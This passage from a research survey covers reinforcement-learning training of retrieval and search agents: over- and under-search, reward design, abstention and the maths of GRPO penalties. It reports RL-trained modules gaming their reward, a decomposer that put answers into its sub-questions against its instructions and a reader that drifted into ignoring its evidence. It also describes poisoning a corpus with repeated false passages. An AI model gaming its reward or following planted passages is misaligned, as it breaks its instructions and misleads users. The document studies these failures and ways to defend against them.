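| Overlap, untrained model | 7.87 | 7.64 | 36.02 | 8.66 |

Three of the four trained agents had lower recall than the untrained model. Search-R1 lost 4.5 points, Tree-GRPO lost 2.8, and IGPO lost a negligible half a point. The fourth, GiGPO, which compares actions taken from similar states, gained almost 10 points.

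Recall doesn't measure whether a query finds anything new. Once an agent has the passage on the novel, a query that retrieves only Le Guin's biography has the same recall as one that retrieves only the novel's passage again, though only the first makes progress. Search-R1's low overlap shows that it learned to look for new documents, which may partly make up for its lower recall. The untrained model also had an easier task, since it only had to write a query and could build on the trained agent's earlier searches.

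The results still agree with *CO-GRAFT* that an agent can score higher without writing better queries. They also show that better queries don't guarantee better answers. GiGPO had by far the highest recall, but its accuracy was slightly below Search-R1's, perhaps because it stopped sooner. IGPO was the most accurate on these questions even though 40% of its search results repeated earlier ones.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these habits to the way each method assigns credit. GiGPO gives more weight to actions near the end of a rollout, which favours short searches. IGPO rewards every gain in information, so an agent can receive more reward by continuing to search even when its final answer is wrong. Rewarding single steps can therefore improve one part of the search and make another worse. A developer who adds such a reward needs to check the queries, the number of searches and the answers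 separately.

Judging each step more strictly may help. Wang and colleagues use the language model GPT-oss-120B to judge every search in a successful rollout. A search counts only if it brings new, relevant evidence and the agent's reasoning is sound. The searches that count share the credit. Suppose a successful rollout has an advantage of 1.22 and contains a search for *The Dispossessed*, a repeat of that search, and a search for Le Guin's education. Ordinary GRPO gives each search 1.22. This method gives the repeated search zero and the other two 1.22 × 3/2 = 1.83 each. Searches in failed rollouts still get equal credit, because a reasonable search may fail if the corpus lacks the evidence.

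On 400 hard questions, the method raised Qwen3-8B's exact match from 29.88% with ordinary GRPO to 31.38%, a gain of six questions. The score fell below ordinary GRPO when the judge assessed only whether a search had found useful evidence (28.56%) or only the reasoning (29.19%). These differences are small and could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that rewarding retrieval alone is not enough if the agent then misreads the results.

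### Unnecessary and missing searches

Over-search means searching for something the model could have answered from memory or earlier results. Under-search means answering without a search and getting it wrong. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) measured both in the Qwen2.5-7B versions of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher on four multi-hop question sets.

| Agent | Searches that were unnecessary | Steps without a search that were wrong |
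|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63.0% |

One study measured over-search by stopping the agent just before each search and telling it to answer the query from its own knowledge. If another model, QwQ-32B, judged this answer equivalent to the agent's answer after searching, the search counted as unnecessary. To measure under-search, GPT-4o answered the same sub-question as the agent, and QwQ-32B compared the two answers.

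Both measures have weaknesses. The over-search test checks whether the two answers agree, not whether they are right, so a search can count as unnecessary when the agent makes the same mistake both times. It also relies on hindsight. An agent that is unsure whether Le Guin went to Radcliffe has good reason to check, even if its guess is correct. The under-search test counts every wrong step without a search, including steps where the agent already had the evidence and misread it.

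Counting searches gives a rougher check. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 made more searches than the question had hops in 51.2% of cases, compared with 10.6% for R1-Searcher. Search-R1 answered 31% of questions correctly when it made as many searches as there were hops, and 17% when it made more. The extra searches may not have caused the errors, since an agent that can't find the evidence is likely to keep searching.

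*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how over-search develops during training. When the agent was rewarded only for its answer, it was searching in almost every attempt by step 50. The share of searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. A correct answer earns the same reward after two searches as after four, so the reward does not discourage the extra ones.

The same reward can therefore produce agents that search too much and agents that never search. The starting model seems to matter. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after training with an ordinary reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was wrong in 57.6% of the steps it took without searching, compared with 47.5% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It also reports that the Llama model relied more on memory early in training.

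### Training agents to search only when necessary

The simplest way to discourage unnecessary searches is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each search, but this can make an agent avoid searches it needs. When Tang and colleagues tried it, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of ordinary training, and the training run collapsed around step 250. A fixed rule also becomes outdated as the model learns. In their experiment, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

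HiPRAG instead rewards good decisions in both directions. During training, GPT-4.1 mini checks whether each search was necessary, and GPT-5 mini checks whether each step without a search was correct. If the final answer and format are right, the reward is

1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps).

An agent earns no bonus when its answer is wrong, so it can't earn one through tidy decisions alone. *CRISP* (2026) similarly rewards a higher share of critical searches only when the answer is correct.

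An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shows why the reward has to cover both faults. Accuracy here is the share of answers that contain the reference answer.

| Bonus for avoiding | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | **4.9%** | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | **16.9%** |
| Both | **64.1%** | **4.9%** | 38.1% |

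Discouraging unnecessary searches alone made the agent skip more of the necessary ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came from reducing under-search.

In a like-for-like comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3% with HiPRAG, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. HiPRAG's headline claim is a larger drop in over-search, from more than 27% to 2.3%, but those two figures come from different tests. The older test let the model see its earlier work before answering from memory, while HiPRAG's test gives it only the query.

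SAAS adjusts its penalty to what the model currently knows. For each training question, the model makes some attempts with search and some without:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question carries a penalty.
- If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer.
- In unclear cases, there is no penalty.

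The penalty applies only to correct answers and starts only after the agent has learned to use the search engine. Applying it from the beginning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 40.9%.

Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with two of the earlier methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The last two columns show how often the agent searched when it could have answered from memory, and what share of all searches were redundant.

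| Agent | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | **49.8%** | 2.19 | 100.0% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | **0.97** | **45.9%** | **6.3%** |

SAAS used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and was about one point less accurate. The table also shows how much over-search rates depend on the definition. HiPRAG had an over-search rate of 2.3% in its own test, but here it searched on every question that the model could have answered from memory.

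During training, AutoSearch has the agent write a provisional answer after every search. If the first correct answer comes after *n* searches, the question is taken to need *n*. Each of those searches adds about 0.4/*n* − 0.05 to the reward, and each later search subtracts 0.1. For the question about *The Dispossessed*, two useful searches would add 0.15 each, and a third would reduce the total from 0.30 to 0.20. On Qwen2.5-7B base, AutoSearch averaged 48.0% exact match over six question sets with 1.27 searches per question, compared with 46.8% and 2.36 for Search-R1. On the 3B model, removing the efficiency reward increased the searches from 1.36 to 3.28 and lowered accuracy by one point, so most of the additional searches were wasted.

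Another approach rewards the agent for a correct answer only if it was also confident in its queries. *Search Wisely* measures confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its queries, and a correct answer earns no reward if this is below 0.4. On a 3B model, the method raised exact match from 0.309 to 0.344 and reduced under-search from 42.0% to 34.7%, but over-search fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%. The method didn't work when training started from scratch, so Wu and colleagues had to start with an agent already trained with Search-R1.

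Most of these remedies discourage searching when the model can answer correctly from memory. This saves time on stable facts about Wikipedia subjects, but it is riskier when the documents are newer than the model or when a user needs to see the evidence. AutoSearch could teach an agent to stop after the passage on the novel if it can already recall that Le Guin went to Radcliffe. A developer who wants answers based on documents would need to check that the retrieved text supports them before penalising further searches.

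### Larger search budgets

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent with a larger search budget does at least as well as one with a smaller budget, as might be expected since it can stop early. They trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns. The table gives average exact match over five question sets, with the same limit in training and testing.

| Turn limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
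|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **49.49** | **47.23** | **49.12** | 44.63 |
| 8 | 44.29 | 43.39 | 45.18 | **44.74** |
| 16 | 37.87 | 44.96 | 42.21 | 42.69 |
| 32 | 43.25 | 42.29 | 44.89 | 44.29 |

With a limit of 32 turns instead of 4, three of the methods lost between 4.2 and 6.2 points, while Tree-GRPO's score hardly changed. The scores don't fall steadily as the limit rises, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the pattern.

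The loss comes from training with the larger limit, not from allowing more turns in the test. The Search-R1 agent trained with 4 turns scored 49.49% whether the test allowed 4 turns or 32, because it made fewer than two searches on average either way. Across all the agents, allowing more turns in the test than in training raised the score by at most about half a point.

Training with a large turn limit can also make an agent dependent on it. The Search-R1 agent trained with 32 turns averaged 5.4 searches, and its score fell from 43.25% to 22.12% when the test allowed only 4 turns. The GiGPO agent trained with 32 turns averaged only 1.4 searches, yet it scored 4.9 points lower than the version trained with 4. Excessive searching during the test can't explain that lower score, which is consistent with the instability other researchers have seen in long training runs. These search counts come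 from the paper's detailed tables, but its main text gives higher figures, about 8 for Search-R1 and 4 for GiGPO.

The question sets limit what this experiment can show. Zhao and colleagues note that eight searches are nearly always enough for these multi-hop questions, so an agent has little opportunity to benefit from being allowed 32. The best agent needed fewer than two on average. The result supports keeping the budget small for questions like these, but it doesn't apply to research tasks that take dozens of searches, such as those DR Tulu 2 was built for. A fair test of large budgets would require training and evaluating agents on questions that a handful of searches can't answer.

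## Misleading evidence and answers from memory

The usual tests use Wikipedia, where most passages are correct. On the web or in a company's files, a search can return a passage that is wrong, several copies of the same mistake, or a correct passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. A model that always follows the passage will repeat any errors in it, but retrieval is of little use if the model always answers from memory.

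### Models without search training

Recent models nearly always answer from a single passage rather than from memory when the two conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, each preceded by one sentence with a wrong answer. In a second test, the models answered from memory before they saw the sentence. In a third, on 100 questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the wrong sentence.

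| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

A single instruction reversed the result for the three closed models. Once a model had committed to an answer, the subject's fame also affected how often it followed the wrong sentence. Claude did so on 95% of questions about the least known subjects and 72% of those about the best known.

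*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results. Jeripity Venkata attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers wrote the false passages. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced only the name of the correct answer, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer, and models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. When other researchers used fluent, consistent false passages, models followed them about 96% of the time. Real search results are longer and messier than one invented sentence, so the percentages in the table may not apply to a working pipeline.

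Repetition makes a false claim more convincing to a model, even when the copies add no evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people, which they couldn't check against memory and could judge true, false or unsure. Microsoft's Phi-4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies of it. Gemini Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded reports. Gemini Pro accepted none when a note explained where the reports came from, but search results rarely include such a note.

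False claims are also more likely to mislead a model when they match a mistake it might have made anyway. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted such errors more often than equally frequent errors that were less plausible to them. Tests that insert arbitrary wrong answers can therefore underestimate the risk.

### Search agents given false documents

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 search systems by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document per query and could be told to make it false, irrelevant or obviously untrustworthy. When the documents were accurate, Search-R1 scored between 78% and 80% whether they seemed to come from reputable sites or known fake-news sites. Ignoring the source did no harm in this test, but it would not protect Search-R1 from a false story on a fake-news site.

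When every document was false, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Without search, GPT-5-mini scored 66% and Search-R1 scored 32%, which suggests that many of these correct answers came from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions the models couldn't answer from memory, accuracy with false documents fell almost to zero. A correct answer on HotpotQA can therefore mean that an agent ignored its evidence.

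Rousseau and colleagues conclude that training with narrow rewards tends to produce brittle agents. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they compared small open agents with OpenAI's closed models and didn't test the open models before search training.

### A reader that stopped following its passages

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (July 2026), Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker followed one model through its training. In their retrieval pipeline, one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rewrites the question as a query, a keyword retriever fetches the evidence, and a second copy, the reader, answers yes or no. The reader is instructed to answer from the passages and not to rely on outside knowledge that conflicts with them. After a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the pipeline with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, rewarding only the final answer.

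The passages were edited to imply the opposite answer, as a test of whether the reader used its evidence. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California. The edited ones put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows its evidence should answer no.

During reinforcement learning, the share of answers that followed the edited passages fell from 0.86 to 0.54, while accuracy on the ordinary questions rose. A reader that ignored the passages would have scored 0.506. The paper's table of final results gives 0.589 instead of 0.54, but that is still a large drop from 0.86.

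Cao and colleagues call this role drift. They attribute it to the retriever sometimes returning the wrong passage, which often made answering from memory safer, and to the reward being the same whichever source the reader used. The reader didn't control the searching, so a search loop can't have caused the drift, and rewarding only the final answer was enough to produce it. Search-R1 and similar agents receive the same kind of reward, so they have the same incentive to answer from memory.

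Other experiments had similar results. In *GRACE* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on answer F1 alone raised its F1 but made its reasoning less faithful to the supplied text, with the faithfulness score falling from 67.7 to 63.6. This experiment also had no search loop. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents trained only on outcomes could answer well without reasoning faithfully from what they retrieved. *ConvMem* (2026) describes a trained agent that read a document naming the filmmaker "Lev Yilmaz" but answered "Levni Yilmaz", a typing error in the dataset's reference answer.

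The reader followed the edited passages at a rate of 0.659 before any training and 0.86 after supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning mostly undid that improvement. Given an unrelated passage, the trained reader still answered 18.7% of questions correctly, close to the untrained model's 20.5%. The test had only 176 questions, too few to show whether the reader ended up worse than it began. Yes-or-no questions are also unusually easy to answer correctly without evidence.

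### A decomposer that planted the answers

Cao and colleagues found a different shortcut in a second pipeline, which they trained on MuSiQue. A 7-billion-parameter decomposer reads the question and its supporting passages, then splits the question into simpler ones. A much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter solver answers these in order. The decomposer has instructions to leave the answers out of the simpler questions.

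One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question was where Imperial, Texas, is, but its next sub-questions already included the name Pecos County. The decomposer had taken that answer from the passages, which left the solver less to do.

During training, the share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60, with most of the rise coming suddenly after the fourth of ten passes through the data. Accuracy rose by an average of 31.0 points over three runs, but by only 5.7 points when the researchers restricted the decomposer to its role of splitting up questions. The restriction therefore removed about 82% of the average gain. Averaging the percentage lost in each run gives 86%, though this varied widely between runs. Some of the lost gain may have come from legitimate learning that the restriction also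 blocked, rather than from planted answers.

### Role Anchor and its price

The constraint, called Role Anchor, preserves the effect that a module's instructions had before reinforcement learning. For each possible next token *v*, it compares the model's probabilities under the role prompt and under a neutral prompt:

u(v) = log P(v | role prompt) − log P(v | neutral prompt).

The software computes *u* for each of the five most likely tokens and subtracts the average of the five values from each, because raising every token's score equally wouldn't change the model's choice. It does the same with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two sets of values, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

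Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers in the Mount Diablo example. Before reinforcement learning, the role prompt raises the probability of "no" from 0.2 to 0.8, so *u* is 1.39 for "no" and −1.39 for "yes". Later, it raises the probability of "no" only from 0.2 to 0.3. After centring, the values are 0.27 for "no" and −0.27 for "yes", and the penalty before weighting is (1.39 − 0.27)² = 1.25. The model can still improve its answers, but it loses reward if its instructions stop affecting them.

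With Role Anchor, the reader followed the edited passages at a rate of 0.869, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 0.447 to 0.380. In a separate set of runs, a weaker penalty improved both measures, raising accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. The unconstrained reader did much worse in those runs than in the main experiment, so they are weak evidence that a mild constraint does not reduce accuracy. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

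Other researchers reward the use of evidence directly. In *GRACE*, adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps improved F1 and faithfulness. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) addresses agents that search mainly to confirm a guess by penalising reasoning steps that don't use the retrieved text.

### Eight copies of a false claim

*ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, November 2026) tested search agents with repeated false claims, using 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and the standard Search-R1 setup. For each question, a language model wrote short passages that paraphrased the same plausible wrong answer without support. The researchers added one, three or eight of these passages to the 2018 Wikipedia and left the true source in place.

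One question was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887, but eight added passages falsely gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, received three of those passages and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

The main measure is deference, the share of originally correct answers that switched to the false claim. With eight copies, deference was 66% for Search-R1 and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search training. It was 63% for the 32-billion-parameter version, also without search training, so a larger model didn't help.

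A single false document can cause much of the harm that several do. One copy overturned 48% of Search-R1's correct answers, and eight copies overturned 66%. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that one misleading document raised the share of research reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, while further documents had little effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) also describes agents that had solved tasks but failed them after one false document was added. Extra copies may affect Search-R1 more because it receives only three passages at a time.

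### How the copies hide the true source

The copies worked mainly by filling the top search results and ending the search early. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the original corpus and about 1.9 with eight copies. Searches fell by the same amount when the copies stated the correct answer, so the agent stopped because it had found an answer, true or not.

Yang and colleagues then separated attempts that retrieved the true source from those that missed it. The table covers questions that each agent answered correctly on the original corpus. The trained agent is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained with an exact-match reward.

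| Agent | False copies | Reached true source | Deferred after reaching it | Deferred after missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| Untrained | 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| Untrained | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Trained | 3 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 72.2% |
| Trained | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |

Agents that reached the source deferred about a third of the time, even with eight copies in the corpus. Training helped the agent reach the source more often, but made it more likely to accept the false claim when it didn't reach the source. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also found that accuracy depended heavily on reaching the evidence. On 366 questions where only some agents retrieved the evidence, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

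More searching helps only if the queries lead to the source. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it still deferred to the false passages on 55.5% of questions with eight copies. For example, one question asked who wrote a song by the performer of *The Story*. The false passages named Tim Hanseroth, so Search-R1 searched for him, learned that he writes songs for the performer, Brandi Carlile, and accepted the claim. The correct answer was his twin, Phil. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by poisoning a corpus with a handful of crafted passages.

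### How much of the weakness comes from training

Most of the weakness to repetition was present before search training. The five-point gap between Search-R1 and its base model is small, and it is uncertain because both models answered few questions correctly on the original corpus (about 300 for Search-R1 and 200 for the base model). The gap is 10 points in another of the paper's tables (69.1% for Search-R1 and 58.8% for the base model). Only the base model's prompt allowed it to abstain, but giving Search-R1 a similar prompt hardly changed how much it deferred.

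The effect of training also varied by model. Exact-match training raised deference from 62.5% to 71.5% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 58.8% to 67.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Deference in seven published agents ranged from 58.6% to 72.9%. Training can therefore make the problem worse, but an untrained search loop isn't a safe alternative because it also defers often.

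The same reward can lead one model to ignore its passages, as in role drift, and others to accept them too readily. With an unreliable retriever and yes-or-no questions, answering from memory often earned the reward. On an ordinary Wikipedia corpus, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, so accepting it usually earns the reward.

A puzzle experiment supports this explanation. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on games in which a key usually opens a chest but occasionally only a hammer works. After the key failed once, trying it again was the better choice, and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of switching to the hammer from 22% to 10%. After two failures, switching was better, and training raised its probability from 56% to 77%. Training strengthened whichever choice earned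 more reward, whether that meant keeping the old habit or following the new evidence.

### Training agents to look past the copies

The puzzle also shows why reward alone may not teach an agent to look for the true source. When the original games rarely showed the right switch, the models almost never tried it, so none of 90 training runs learned it. Search agents likewise rarely look past the false copies, so there is little good behaviour to reward.

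EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues' training method, therefore starts with examples of successful searches. A 32-billion-parameter model receives the titles of the articles that lead to the answer as hints, and keeps searching after it finds false claims. The researchers keep its successful attempts, remove the hints and train the smaller model to imitate what remains. They then train the smaller model with reinforcement learning on corpora with true copies, false copies, edited sources or missing sources. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the agent retrieved the source and 0.25 if it didn't. The agent also receives a bonus for finding the source and the articles that lead to it.

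The next table compares results for Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG is a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones without training the agent. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average exact match on the seven usual question sets.

| System | Deference, 8 false copies | Accuracy, 8 false copies | Accuracy, 8 true copies | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
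| Untrained | 58.8 | 5.5 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Untrained with TrustRAG | 22.8 | 9.4 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Search-R1 | 69.1 | 6.8 | **56.6** | **38.4** |
| EchoSpec | 28.9 | 16.7 | 43.8 | 34.9 |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | **12.8** | **19.0** | 28.0 | 34.0 |

EchoSpec roughly halved deference, but the agent still answered only about one question in six correctly when the corpus contained eight false copies. TrustRAG reduced deference further without training, but accuracy stayed below 10% because removing false passages doesn't retrieve the true source. Both stages of EchoSpec's training were necessary, as deference was 47.2% with the examples alone and 69.4% without them.

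The training also lowers the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions, to 3.5 points below Search-R1's, partly because the agent now sometimes abstains. It also benefits less from repeated claims that are true. The protection carried over to two retrievers that the agent hadn't trained with, but less well to new wording. Deference was 19.0% when the same model wrote the training and test claims, and 38.8% when a different model wrote the test claims.

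On the live web, an agent can also try to avoid unreliable sites. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, rewarded an agent for using search operators, such as those that limit results by site or date. The share of queries with such operators rose from 10% to 75%, but accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than DeepResearcher's on six question sets. The researchers didn't plant false documents, so these scores don't measure how well the agent would resist them.

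## Answering when the evidence is missing

A retriever doesn't signal when the corpus lacks an answer. It returns its top few passages, however poor the best match is. If the corpus lacked Le Guin's biography, a search for her education would still return three passages, perhaps about her novels or about what a first degree is. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that a search agent then sees irrelevant text instead of a sign that the search failed. The model in a retrieval pipeline has the same problem, so in both designs the model has to notice that the answer is missing and decide whether to abstain.

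### Pipelines with insufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models detect that evidence is missing. They call retrieved text sufficient for a question if it makes some answer plausible. The answer need not be true, so a passage with a false date can be sufficient. But the text must contain every fact needed to connect the question to an answer. The passage on *The Dispossessed* names the right author, yet it is insufficient for a question about her degree.

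Retrieval made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, because retrieval supplied many of the answers. The models' behaviour with insufficient context is more informative, and the table shows how many questions each model got wrong, declined or got right out of 52 difficult ones that people had labelled as having insufficient context.

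| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |

On larger samples from three public question sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. In others, the text gave one fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. A system that always abstained when the context was insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

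Joren and colleagues combine two signals. A separate model labels whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question, and the answering model estimates how likely it is to be right. The system abstains when the combined score falls below an adjustable threshold. With Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the system answered.

Fine-tuning was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. After training, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% of test questions to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the original answers alone eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples only slightly offset the effect of the other examples.

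Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, found the same weakness in 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused many of the 300 questions with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B answered fewer of the questions with insufficient evidence than Qwen3-32B (40.7% against 48.7%), but it refused more of those with sufficient evidence (27.0% against 11.7%).

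The difficulty of such a test depends on how researchers remove the evidence. On one reading-comprehension set, Chen and colleagues separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly by counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage. The same count worked little better than chance when annotators had written the unanswerable questions about that passage. This may help explain why other results look better. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing. The instruction failed when the evidence was misleading, and 59.6% of the answers then repeated the planted error, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026).

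### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning favours abstaining only if it earns more than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the agent's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering therefore pays better than abstaining when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose a search for Le Guin's education fails, and the answer "Columbia University" has a 20% chance of being right. Giving that answer would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent should abstain. If it instead recalls "Radcliffe" from training, with a 70% chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A developer who wants answers only when the agent is at least 90% likely to be right has to set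 λ to 9.

Search-R1's exact-match reward sets λ to 0. The threshold is then also 0, so guessing pays even after every search has failed.

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in EchoSpec, their training against repeated false claims. EchoSpec gives a smaller reward for a right answer when the agent hasn't retrieved the source, which raises the threshold in those cases from 0.1/1.1 = 9% to 0.1/0.35 = 29%. The formula gives the best policy for a given reward, but an agent can follow that policy only if it can estimate its chance of being right.

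### How GRPO cancels the penalty

GRPO can remove the effect of λ because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of five attempts with three wrong answers and two abstentions:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −0.1 | −1 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Group mean | −0.06 | −0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.82 | −0.82 |
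| Advantage of abstaining | +1.22 | +1.22 |

Making the penalty λ ten times larger also makes the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards ten times larger, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. Yang and colleagues prove this for every group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions. With *k* abstentions among *G* attempts, the advantage of abstaining is √((G − k)/k) for any positive λ.

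The size of the penalty still matters when at least one attempt succeeds. If one of the three wrong answers were right instead, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.38 with λ = 0.1 and +0.27 with λ = 1. The cancellation therefore affects hard questions most, because groups without a right answer are common there, and in those groups a tiny penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one.

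This can make an agent abstain far too often. In Yang and colleagues' runs with λ = 0.1, ordinary GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. To prevent this, they subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. In the group above, abstaining then has an advantage of 0.06 with the smaller penalty and 0.6 with the larger one.

### Abstention disappears during training

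An exact-match reward has the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and a prompt that allowed it to abstain. They tested it on multi-hop questions whose evidence they had removed from the corpus. To make sure the evidence was gone, they searched for each answer repeatedly, hid the passages that contained it, and discarded the question if such passages still turned up after four rounds. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 training steps, the rate had fallen to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

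The loss depends partly on the prompt. The published Search-R1 model abstained on 0.2% of the questions with its usual prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, but on 36.6% with a prompt that allowed it, so the model could still abstain after training. But with that prompt it also abstained on 30.2% of questions when the evidence was still in the corpus, so removing the evidence made little difference.

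The same was true of models without search training. All the models in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Some abstentions were reasonable even when the evidence was available, because the agent hadn't found it. Still, the original 47% abstention rate mostly reflected a general tendency to abstain rather than an ability to detect missing evidence, and exact-match training removed most of that tendency.

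Search can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch* that search agents can produce more harmful output than their base models, especially after training that rewards only correct answers.

### A search tool that reports its own failures

In October 2026, Chandradevan and colleagues tested whether agents would abstain if the search tool reported that it had found nothing. They used 257 questions from NQ and 300 from HotpotQA, with a BM25 index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the full index and once without the articles that held the evidence or any other passage that contained the answer. Without those passages, an agent could answer correctly only from memory.

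With the ordinary tool, the agents gave many wrong answers when the evidence was missing, and 65% of these answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then replaced the passages with a message that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The agents had no advance notice that the tool could return this message. The table averages results across the two question sets without the evidence. Attempts not counted in the last three columns ended without an answer.

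| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained after the message | Wrong after the message | Right from memory after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
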